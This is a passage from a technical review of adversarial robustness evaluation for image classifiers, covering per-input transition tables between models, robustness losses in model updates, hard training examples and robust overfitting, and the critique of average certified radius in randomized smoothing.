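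The worst case in this ranking is the worst single attack. An attacker who can pick a different attack for each image would do at least as well, so union accuracy over the 180 attacks is equal to or lower than accuracy under the worst single attack. Dai and colleagues chose not to rank by union accuracy because one very hard attack could determine the whole score. Their method searches for the smallest strength at which each attack type makes the model misclassify each image, so one could compute union accuracy from its results for any chosen combination of strengths.

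More recent work has widened the range of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still relies on MultiRobustBench as evidence that average robustness can improve even when the worst case is catastrophic. It also lists another work by Dai and colleagues, on attacks that evolve over time. According to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), OODRobustBench tests whether robust models stay robust when both the data and the threat model change. Scionis and colleagues add $\ell_0$ changes, which RobustBench does not cover, but they rank the models separately for each norm. Gowal and colleagues' model ranks first of 20 for $\ell_\infty$, but 13th for $\ell_0$, 14th for $\ell_1$ and 16th for $\ell_2$.

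## Which inputs are gained and which are lost when one robust model replaces another?

A transition table compares two models input by input. An evaluator classifies each test input as robustly correct, fragile or wrong under model A and again under model B, then counts the inputs in each combination. Here is an invented example with 1,000 inputs.

| | B: robustly correct | B: fragile | B: wrong | Total for A |
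|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: robustly correct | 540 | 50 | 10 | 600 |
| A: fragile | 70 | 160 | 20 | 250 |
| A: wrong | 10 | 20 | 120 | 150 |
| Total for B | 620 | 230 | 150 | 1,000 |

The totals give the usual averages, with clean accuracy at 85% for both models and robust accuracy at 60% for model A and 62% for model B. The individual cells show that 80 inputs gain robustness (70 + 10) and 60 lose it (50 + 10). Clean accuracy stays the same because model B misclassifies 30 unmodified inputs that model A got right and correctly classifies 30 that model A got wrong.

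The change in robust accuracy depends only on the difference between gains and losses:

$$\text{change in robust accuracy}=\frac{\text{gained}-\text{lost}}{n}=\frac{80-60}{1000}=2\ \text{points}.$$

The same two-point improvement could come from 20 gains and no losses, or from 400 gains and 380 losses. If the two models failed independently, we would expect $600\times0.38=228$ losses. The table has only 60, so these models mostly fail on the same inputs.

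Those 60 losses are 6% of all inputs but 10% of the inputs on which model A was robustly correct. The second figure matters more to someone who already relies on model A. The losses also differ in severity, because model B fails only under attack on 50 of these inputs but fails even without an attack on the other 10.

### Losses in model updates

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied such losses in ordinary image classification, without attacks. They call an input a "negative flip" if the old model classified it correctly and the new one does not, and they argue that reducing these flips can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error. Their training method pushes the new model towards the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the images that the old model got right.

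*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to attacks. A "robustness negative flip" is an input on which the attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. The invented table has 30 negative flips and 60 robustness negative flips. Both counts include the 10 inputs that go from robustly correct to wrong.

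Angioni and colleagues compared seven CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 2,000 test images, with changes of up to 8/255. They ran Auto-PGD separately against each model. Reusing the old model's attack images would not be enough, because different nearby images may fool the new model. Whenever a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images lost their robustness.

The table below shows four of these replacements, with models named after their developers. The gains are calculated from the losses and the change in robust accuracy.

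| Old model | New model | Robust accuracy | Images lost | Images gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Hendrycks | 58.45% → 59.35% | 126 | 144 |
| Rade | Hendrycks | 59.10% → 59.35% | 109 | 114 |
| Hendrycks | Carmon | 59.35% → 63.30% | 99 | 178 |
| Engstrom | Carmon | 55.85% → 63.30% | 65 | 214 |

Replacing Rice's model with Hendrycks's gains 144 images and loses 126, a net gain of 18. A later section explains how to test whether a difference like this could be due to chance. Replacing Engstrom's model with Carmon's gives the largest improvement but still loses 65 images.

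Weak attacks can make these counts too high or too low. If the attack misses an adversarial example against the old model and finds one against the new model, the evaluator records a loss that never happened. If it misses one against the new model, the evaluator can fail to record a real loss. The measured number of losses is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true number, unlike measured robust accuracy, which is an upper bound.

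Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) give an idea of the size of the error in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They ran Auto-PGD with the same loss as Angioni and colleagues and then with a loss of their own. The new loss lowered the robust accuracy of Rice's model by 1.64 points and that of Hendrycks's by 1.29 points. Errors of that size could explain some of the 6.30% of images lost between these two models, but probably not most of them. They are also larger than the difference in robust accuracy between the two models, so it is less certain than the table suggests which one is more robust.

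The seven models also differ in architecture, training method and data, so comparing them can't show how many images would be gained or lost by retraining the same model with different random starting values. Some of the 2% to 6% may come from this randomness.

To reduce the losses, Angioni and colleagues start from the new, more robust model $f_{\text{new}}$ and fine-tune a copy $f$ of it. For each attacked training image $x'$ with label $y$, they minimize

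$$(1-\alpha-\beta)\,L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f,f_{\text{new}}\big)+\beta\,\mathbf 1\big[f_{\text{old}}(x')\text{ is correct}\big]\,D\big(f,f_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $D$ is half the squared distance between the raw scores of two models on $x'$. The second term keeps the fine-tuned model close to the new model everywhere. The third pulls it towards the old model, but only where the old model is right.

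Angioni and colleagues tested the method on ten replacements in which the new model had better clean and robust accuracy, choosing those with the most robustness losses. On average, fine-tuning reduced robustness losses by 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000, and clean losses by 1.00 point. It increased robustness losses in three of the ten cases. They say that the method only mitigates the problem.

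Yan and colleagues' original method, which fine-tunes on unmodified images, did far worse under attack. In one replacement, it cut the share of images lost without attack from 3.27% to 1.12% but raised the share lost under attack from 5.25% to 40.35%. A developer who tracked only the losses without attack would have seen an improvement.

### How far robust models agree

Schwinn and colleagues also compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, attacking each one separately. All 17 classified 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, and all 17 misclassified 2,471. On the remaining 4,210 images, some models were right and others wrong.

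The robust accuracies of the 17 models ranged from about 47% to 64%. If the models had failed independently, we would expect all of them to succeed on less than one image and all of them to fail on less than one. If the failures had been nested, so that every weaker model failed wherever a stronger one did, the models would have split, with some succeeding and others failing, on only 1,687 images. The actual pattern lies between these extremes. All the models failed on a large number of images, and they split on an even larger number.

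At least one of the 17 models withstood the attack on 7,529 images, whereas the best single model did so on 6,392. The current RobustBench leader classifies 7,371 images correctly under AutoAttack, so it must succeed on at least 979 images that the best of the 17 failed on. It could do this without classifying any of the 2,471 images that all 17 failed on correctly. A new count with current models would show whether progress since 2021 includes any of those 2,471 images.

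Birds, cats, deer and dogs are common among the shared failures. These failures include images that models misclassify even without an attack, which Schwinn and colleagues do not separate out. For most models, the gradients on the unmodified images already differed between images that all models classified correctly under attack and images that all models misclassified. This suggests that something about the images themselves, apart from the particular attack, makes them vulnerable.

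Two models agree on a clean image if they predict the same class, even if that class is wrong. In the invented table, both models classify 820 of the 1,000 clean images correctly and both misclassify 120. They may give the same wrong label to all, some or none of those 120, so they agree on between 82% and 94% of the images.

Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust models trained for the same task become highly similar, regardless of architecture. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this on networks of up to seven architectures, trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of different sizes. On ordinary images, models trained against larger perturbations agreed with each other less on average.

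Part of this fall may come from lower accuracy. For two models with clean accuracies $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{agreement}\ \le\ 1-|a-b|.$$

Klabunde and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2 have ImageNet accuracies of 75.80% and 76.98%, so they must agree on at least 52.78% of images. The versions trained against the largest changes have accuracies of 62.83% and 66.90%, which lowers the minimum to 29.73%. The maximum possible agreement falls only slightly, from 98.82% to 95.93%. They found that agreement rises with robustness when measured relative to this range, although they consider the minimum unlikely. They also note that observed agreement was well below the maximum, so the differences in accuracy did not force the models to disagree as much as they did.

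The disagreement seems to arise mainly in the last layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet models with a newly trained one and left the other layers unchanged, the resulting models agreed with each other more than the original robust models or ordinary models did. The new versions were less accurate and somewhat less robust. Two robust models can therefore extract similar information from an image and still label it differently. Because these tests used unattacked images, they don't show whether robust models agree more or less under attack.

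### Hard training examples and robust overfitting

Some images are also hard for nearly every model during training. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) score each training image by the share of epochs (passes through the training set) in which the model classifies it correctly under attack. They found similar rankings across different networks, training methods and random starting values, which fits the large set of test-image failures that the models share.

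These hard images play a part in robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. In the later stages of adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that did best on held-out images under attack. A transition table between that version and the final one can show which test images were lost during the extra training.

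Dong and colleagues removed growing numbers of training images, either at random or starting with the hardest, then trained a new model each time and evaluated it with AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training and early stopping, they could remove the hardest 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet and lose less than one point of robust accuracy. Random removal reduced robust accuracy much faster. Robust overfitting disappeared after they removed about the hardest 30% of CIFAR-10.

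Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found the same connection by ranking images by their average loss under attack and training on only 10,000 at a time, with equal numbers from each class. Training on the easiest images produced no robust overfitting, training on random images produced some, and training on the hardest failed with severe overfitting. When they trained on the whole dataset, the model fitted the easy images first, and robust accuracy on the test set began to fall when the loss on the hardest images was dropping fastest. Together with the removal experiments, this timing is good evidence that fitting the hard images caused the fall, though the timing alone does not prove it.

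In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 with and without its 10,000 easiest or hardest training images, and measured the effect on clean accuracy as well.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

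Removing the hardest images from the training set raises the number of robustly correct test images from 5,180 to 5,336, but it also raises the number misclassified even without attack from 1,281 to 1,530. At least 249 test images that were classified correctly without attack therefore become misclassified. The number of fragile images, which are classified correctly only without attack, falls from 3,539 to 3,134. Robust accuracy alone would favor the smaller training set, although the resulting model is less accurate without attack.

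A linear model shows why hard images have more influence in adversarial training. Suppose a correctly classified image has margin $m$, a score that grows with its distance from the decision boundary. In logistic regression, the image's influence on the parameters is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. An attack that lowers every margin by 0.5 changes this factor as follows.

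| | Margin | Factor without attack | Factor under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard image | 1 | 0.269 | 0.378 |
| Easy image | 4 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

The factor rises by 0.109 for the hard image but by only 0.011 for the easy one. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for a linear model, under conditions on the margins and the size of the attack. They saw a similar pattern in experiments with neural networks, where the average error rose sharply on hard images and little on easy ones as $\varepsilon$ grew.

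Hard images can still be useful, though. When Liu and colleagues added training images from easy to hard, the model continued to benefit as long as they used early stopping. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, removing the hardest 20% of the training images improved robust accuracy, but performance fell when they removed more.

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking each image in a single step. This training can collapse suddenly, leaving a model that withstands single-step attacks but has lost nearly all robustness to multi-step ones. The paper divides the training images that the model misclassifies without an attack into three groups: those where the attack leaves the wrong label unchanged, those where it changes the label to a different wrong one, and those where it changes the label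 to the correct one. During a collapse, most of the misclassified images moved into the last group, so the attack was helping the model classify them instead of making the task harder.

When Gui and colleagues trained on clean versions of the misclassified images and attacked only the others, training became more stable, but robust accuracy was lower than when they attacked every image.

### Bad labels, small networks or too large a perturbation?

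Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and mislabelled pictures among the hardest in CIFAR-10, but wrong labels cannot explain most of the effect. Dong and colleagues could remove 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with little loss in performance, yet they cite research that found only a small share of wrong labels in benchmark datasets. After inspecting the hardest images themselves, they also rejected label errors as the full explanation.

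Ordinary training tests more directly whether the hardest images are mostly mislabelled. Lee and colleagues trained one model without attacks on only the 10,000 hardest images and another on the 10,000 easiest. The first reached 77.60% clean accuracy on the test set and the second 78.46%. A model trained on mostly mislabelled images could not have done that well. With adversarial training, the hardest images gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, and the easiest gave 61.63% and 39.56%. The images and labels were the same in both experiments, so the attack made the hard images much less useful for training.

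Lee and colleagues also gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images in the full training set. Test accuracy fell on clean images but hardly changed under attack. Since clean accuracy fell, the original labels must have carried useful information, but the model could not use it to become more robust.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training images, so it was large enough to memorize them under attack. A model trained without those images got 0% on them, which means that nothing it learned from the other 45,000 carried over. Easy images left out of training in the same way still had substantial robust accuracy. The 0% is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the images that models get wrong most often.

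Memorizing an image is easier than learning a rule that also works on new ones, so model size may still matter. Liu and colleagues studied this using the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A small constant helps robustness because small changes to an image then have only small effects. For a broad class of models, they proved a lower bound on the constant of any network that fits its attacked training images well. This bound rises with the difficulty of the images and with $\varepsilon$, and it falls as the number of parameters grows. A larger network could therefore fit the same hard images with a smaller constant. For networks trained at $\varepsilon=8/255$, their estimate of the constant was 39 times as high after training on the 10,000 hardest images as after training on the easiest. These estimates are upper bounds, so the true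 ratio could be different.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, suggest that the usual $\varepsilon$ is too large for some images. Suppose that a picture of a bird and a picture of a deer differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel value. The image halfway between them then lies in the $\varepsilon$-balls of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so the classifier cannot be robustly correct on both pictures. Adversarial training with the same $\varepsilon$ for every image would still push the classifier towards being robust on both, which could lower its clean accuracy.

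Balaji and colleagues' method gives each training image its own perturbation limit $\varepsilon_i$. After a few epochs with a uniform limit, the trainer attacks each image with a limit slightly above its current one. If the model withstands the attack, the trainer raises the limit. Otherwise, it repeats the attack at the current limit and lowers the limit if the model fails again. They found that images with small limits were often ambiguous to people as well, while those with large limits clearly showed one class.

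The results below compare this method with adversarial training at a uniform $\varepsilon$, which was 16/255 for ImageNet. An attack size of zero means clean accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Attack size | Uniform $\varepsilon$ | Adaptive $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 | 83.20% | 87.26% |
| | 8/255 | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0 | 55.11% | 63.90% |
| | 8/255 | 19.91% | 17.11% |
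| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0 | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| | 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| | 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| | 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

On ImageNet, switching to adaptive limits gains at least 10.63% of the images at an attack size of 4/255 and loses at least 13.10% at 16/255. A transition table for these two models would differ greatly between the two sizes, so an evaluator should build one for each size of interest.

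The gains in clean accuracy are large, and measuring them does not require an attack. The robust accuracies are less certain because Balaji and colleagues used PGD with up to 1,000 steps but not AutoAttack, which did not yet exist. A wider CIFAR-10 network gained 1.70 points against PGD but lost 4.57 points against attack images made on a separately trained copy.

These results do not prove that overlapping balls were the problem. The method lowers $\varepsilon_i$ whenever the current model fails, whether the image has a wrong label, lies close to another class or is just difficult for that network. Balaji and colleagues also trained on the clean version of every image that the model misclassified without an attack. The same change lowered robust accuracy in Gui and colleagues' experiment with single-step training, so it may have caused part of the loss here.

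Smaller limits may also help because they keep the model from fitting hard images too closely. Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit while leaving $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 for every image. They replaced each fixed label with a mixture of the label and the model's own past predictions, which gives hard images an easier target. In fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their method reached 51.17% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.48% for a comparable method with fixed labels.

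The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are separate evidence that 8/255 is too large for some images. But most of the attacked images that their model misclassified still showed the labelled object, so an excessive $\varepsilon$ does not justify those errors.

If an image's $\varepsilon$-ball contains a convincing picture of another class, robustness at that $\varepsilon$ is not a reasonable goal, however large the network or dataset. More data or a better training method might still help with an image that stays recognizable throughout its ball. Dong and colleagues' difficulty score and Balaji and colleagues' limits cannot separate these two cases, because both measures depend on a model's errors. People have to look at the attacked images to tell the cases apart.

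## Can an average improve while hard inputs get worse?

An average over test inputs can rise while the hardest ones get worse, and research on certified robustness has a well-documented case. Since 2020, many researchers in that field have compared models by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over a test set. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) showed that ACR rewards gains on easy inputs far more than gains on hard ones, and they want the field to stop using it.

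### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier $f$, the base model, into one with provable robustness to $\ell_2$ changes. The smoothed classifier $g$ runs the base model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the label that wins the most votes. The noise $\delta$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel value:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big].$$

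Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if $p_A>1/2$, no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

in the $\ell_2$ norm can alter the smoothed prediction. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$.

The formula comes from a worst case. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance $s$, the noisy copies shift with it. The vote for the winning label falls fastest if the base model gives that label on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards that boundary. The label's probability then drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-s/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $s=R$.

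Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate it from $N$ noisy copies. They count the votes, calculate a lower bound that holds with confidence $1-\alpha$, and put this bound into the formula. The usual settings are $N=100{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$. Even if all the copies get the same label, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/N}$, because a label with probability $p$ wins all $N$ votes with probability $p^N$. With the usual settings, this bound is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images in this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

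ACR counts every wrong prediction as a radius of zero:

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\big[g(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. As Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) note in *MACER*, the average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. ACR is the certified counterpart of the average distance that the Defense Optimality Index is based on.

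### Why the average favours easy inputs

From here on, $p_A$ means the probability that the base model correctly labels a noisy copy of the input. This equals the earlier $p_A$ whenever the smoothed classifier is right. An input is easy if its $p_A$ is close to 1 and hard if its $p_A$ is below 0.5.

The radius rises with $p_A$ at the rate $\sigma/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. As $p_A$ approaches 1, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ moves far from the centre, where the density is tiny, so the rate becomes very large.

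| $p_A$ | Radius, in units of $\sigma$ | Rate of increase, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.76 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 38 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 2,526 |

Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds $0.76\sigma$ to the radius, which is more than the $0.71\sigma$ added by raising it from 0 to 0.76. The part of that second rise below 0.5 adds nothing.

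Suppose, with $\sigma=1$, that one model has $p_A$ values of 0.99 and 0.70 on two images. Its certified radii are 2.33 and 0.52, which gives an ACR of 1.43. A new model has 0.999 on the first image and 0.45 on the second. It has no guarantee on the second image, but its ACR is higher, at 1.55.

Sun and colleagues concede that a large reward for improving easy inputs doesn't make them easy to improve. Raising the share of noisy copies classified correctly from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine tenths of the remaining errors. The extra distance also protects an easy image just as it would a hard one. Whether it makes up for a lost image depends on whether attackers would make changes that large.

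The cutoff at 0.5 comes from the usual formula, which assumes that all the other votes go to one label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses a radius that also uses the probability of the runner-up, $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2))$. If the correct label has 40% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, this radius is $0.29\sigma$, while the usual formula gives no guarantee.

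### A constant classifier can win

ACR also depends on how many noisy copies the evaluator draws. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the two classes are equal in size and the parameters are $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$. One classifier gives every input the same label, so it is always right on one class and always wrong on the other. A second classifier has $p_A=0.9$ on every input.

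| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, $p_A=0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 50 copies of each input, the constant classifier labels every copy correctly on half of the inputs. For those inputs, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/50}=0.871$ and the radius is 1.13. The radius is 0 on the other half, so the average is 0.565. The second classifier labels about 45 of the 50 copies correctly for each input, which is only enough to prove that $p_A$ is at least about 0.71.

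More copies raise the ACR of both classifiers, but at different rates, and the lead changes twice. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, even though it is right on only half the inputs and the second classifier is right on all of them. The second classifier's ACR cannot exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, whereas the constant classifier's reaches about 1.9 with 100,000 copies and has no upper limit.

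Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR on any dataset if the evaluator draws enough copies. With $K$ classes and $N$ copies, its ACR is at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})/K$. This bound grows so slowly with $N$ that the theorem matters little in practice on a dataset with ten classes. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 copies, a constant classifier gets an ACR of 0.19, and it would need more than $10^{29}$ copies per image to match the simplest trained model's 0.562. ACR's dependence on the sampling budget is a more practical concern, because budgets differ between applications.

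### Evidence from trained models

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 to find out how much the field relied on ACR. Nine of the papers reported ACR. Ten presented a customized model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

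They then compared the resulting models with Gaussian training, the simplest method. It trains the base model on noisy copies with an ordinary loss. SmoothAdv adds adversarial attacks to this training. CAT-RS, the strongest earlier method by ACR on CIFAR-10, applies different losses to easy and hard inputs. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$. Sun and colleagues designed the method in the last row to concentrate on easy inputs.

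| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Concentrating on easy inputs | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Replacing the Gaussian model with CAT-RS raises ACR by 35%, but at least 6.4% of the test images lose their correct prediction. Compared with Gaussian training, the newer methods leave more images with $p_A$ close to 1 but also more with $p_A$ close to 0. Sun and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tried, and on ImageNet.

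The size of the loss depends on how well the Gaussian model was trained. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison at $\sigma=0.25$, MACER, a method that maximizes certified radii directly, beat Gaussian training at radius 0 as well, by 81% to 75%. Sun and colleagues trained their Gaussian model on four noisy copies of each image, and it reached 81.3%, while MACER reached 78.7% in their evaluation. Whether MACER lost accuracy on hard images at this noise level therefore depends on which runs one compares. For CAT-RS, the loss at radius 0 is at least five points at all three noise levels.

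Two distributions of $p_A$ also can't show which images changed. Only a transition table, with $p_A$ for each image under both models, would show how many of the losses were on images that were already difficult for the Gaussian model.

To study training itself, Sun and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each model's parameters. The longer this gradient is for an image, the more that image influences the model's update. With Gaussian training, the average length for easy images was 0.45 times the length for hard ones. The ratio was 0.78 for a method called Consistency, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS. Gradient length is a rough proxy for influence, because gradients from different images can cancel out. The ratios also don't follow ACR exactly, since Consistency has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR. Still, all four methods gave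 easy images more weight relative to hard ones than Gaussian training did.

### Training without the hard images

If ACR mostly rewards easy inputs, a method that neglects the hard ones should score well. Sun and colleagues built such a method from Gaussian training with three changes:

- After 60 or 70 of 150 epochs, they discarded every training image whose $p_A$ was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level.
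- They sampled the remaining images more often the larger their estimated certified radius was.
- They searched for noise that made the base model fail, keeping the length of the noise vector the same, so that easy images still had something to teach.

The next table separates the effect of discarding from that of the whole method on CIFAR-10.

| $\sigma$ | Training images kept | ACR: Gaussian / discarding only / all three | Certified accuracy at radius 0: Gaussian / discarding only / all three |
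|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 / 0.515 / 0.564 | 81.3% / 81.2% / 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.525 / 0.627 / 0.760 | 65.7% / 68.4% / 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.534 / 0.665 / 0.844 | 51.5% / 46.8% / 42.0% |

At $\sigma=0.5$, the Gaussian model in this comparison is weaker than the one in the previous table, which scored 68.7% at radius 0. At that radius, discarding scores 2.7 points higher than the weaker model but 0.3 points lower than the stronger one.

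Discarding images raised ACR at every noise level but clearly lowered accuracy at radius 0 only at $\sigma=1.0$. At $\sigma=0.25$, the drop came mainly from the search for difficult noise, which by itself lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 76.7%. So discarding hard training images is not always what lowers accuracy on hard test images. In adversarial training, removing the hardest images similarly improved robust accuracy. Part of that gain may come from extra training on the remaining images, because Sun and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same.

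They report the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. The previous best values, from CAT-RS, were 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. Over three repeated runs, the new method averaged 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843, so the first two results are close to ties and only the lead at $\sigma=1.0$ is clear. On ImageNet, without the reweighting step, the method recovered 85% to 97% of the ACR improvement that earlier methods had made over Gaussian training.

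The method only has to match the ACR achieved by years of earlier work to support the main argument. It does so while ignoring up to 42% of its training images, so a high ACR is not evidence of robustness across the whole dataset. However, the higher certified accuracies at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues say that the field has made progress.

### The distribution of p_A as a replacement

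Sun and colleagues propose to publish the full distribution of $p_A$, estimated with a large number of noisy copies such as 100,000. For every value $p$, it gives the share of test inputs on which the base model labels noisy copies correctly with probability at least $p$. With unlimited sampling, certified accuracy at radius $r$ is simply the share of inputs with

$$p_A\ge\Phi(r/\sigma).$$

With fewer noisy copies, the required $p_A$ is higher, and a reader can calculate it without running the model again. If a device has time for only 100 copies, with $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, an input needs a $p_A$ of about 0.81 for a certified radius of 0.5. In Sun and colleagues' model, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images reach that value, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. A reader can also work backwards from the certified accuracies in older papers to recover the distribution of $p_A$.

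Under this proposal, one model counts as better than another only if it has a larger share of inputs above every $p$ from 0.5 to 1. At $\sigma=0.5$, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix by this standard. Neither beats Gaussian training, because Gaussian training has the largest share of inputs above each $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.65.

The distributions are comparable only between models with the same noise level. A $p_A$ of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 1.28 at $\sigma=1$. To compare methods across noise levels, Sun and colleagues suggest fixing the sampling budget and reporting, for each radius, each method's best certified accuracy across all values of $\sigma$.

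### The case for keeping an average

Two models often can't be ranked if the better one must have higher certified accuracy at every radius. Zhai and colleagues adopted ACR for this reason. At $\sigma=0.25$, their model had higher certified accuracy than SmoothAdv at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but lower accuracy at 0.75. Someone choosing one model, or one setting among hundreds, needs a way to weigh these differences.

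An average can do this if its weights fit the application. Let $w(r)$ describe how likely attackers are to make a change of size $r$, and let $\mathrm{CA}(r)$ be certified accuracy at that radius. The expected share of inputs with a guarantee is then

$$\int \mathrm{CA}(r)\,w(r)\,dr.$$

ACR weights all radii equally, up to the largest the method can certify. For the models at $\sigma=0.5$, certified accuracies published at radius steps of 0.25 give a rough estimate of the results under other weightings. Average certified accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.5 is 57.4% for Gaussian training and 56.6% for CAT-RS. When the range extends to 0.75, CAT-RS leads by 53.6% to 51.6%.

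Averages also remain useful for tuning. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes choosing the $\sigma$ with the best sum of certified accuracies over several radii, then reporting the accuracy at each radius for that $\sigma$. Readers can then still see where the selected model is weak.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the critique, and practice since then is mixed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still uses ACR as an indicator of overall robustness, along with certified accuracy at separate radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports both. *CEAR* (2026) includes certified accuracy for many radii and noise levels.

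*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) prefers certified accuracy because it penalizes wrong predictions and abstentions. However, a trivial classifier can still score well. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class has 90% certified accuracy at every radius it can certify. Certified accuracy for each class would reveal the problem, because this classifier scores 0% on every other class. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) reports the lowest certified accuracy of any class.

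In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2026), three of the critics, Sun, Mao and Vechev, present a method that chooses a noise level for each input, and they report certified accuracy radius by radius, as they had advised. On CIFAR-10, the method reaches 45.27% at radius 0.5, compared with 39.15% for Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise. At radius 0, however, it reaches 70.53%, compared with 76.51% for Multiscale. The area under the accuracy curve up to radius 2.5 is roughly 0.62 for the new method and 0.57 for Multiscale, so an average would have shown an improvement and hidden the six-point loss at radius 0.

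## Why do some classes stay weak after adversarial training?

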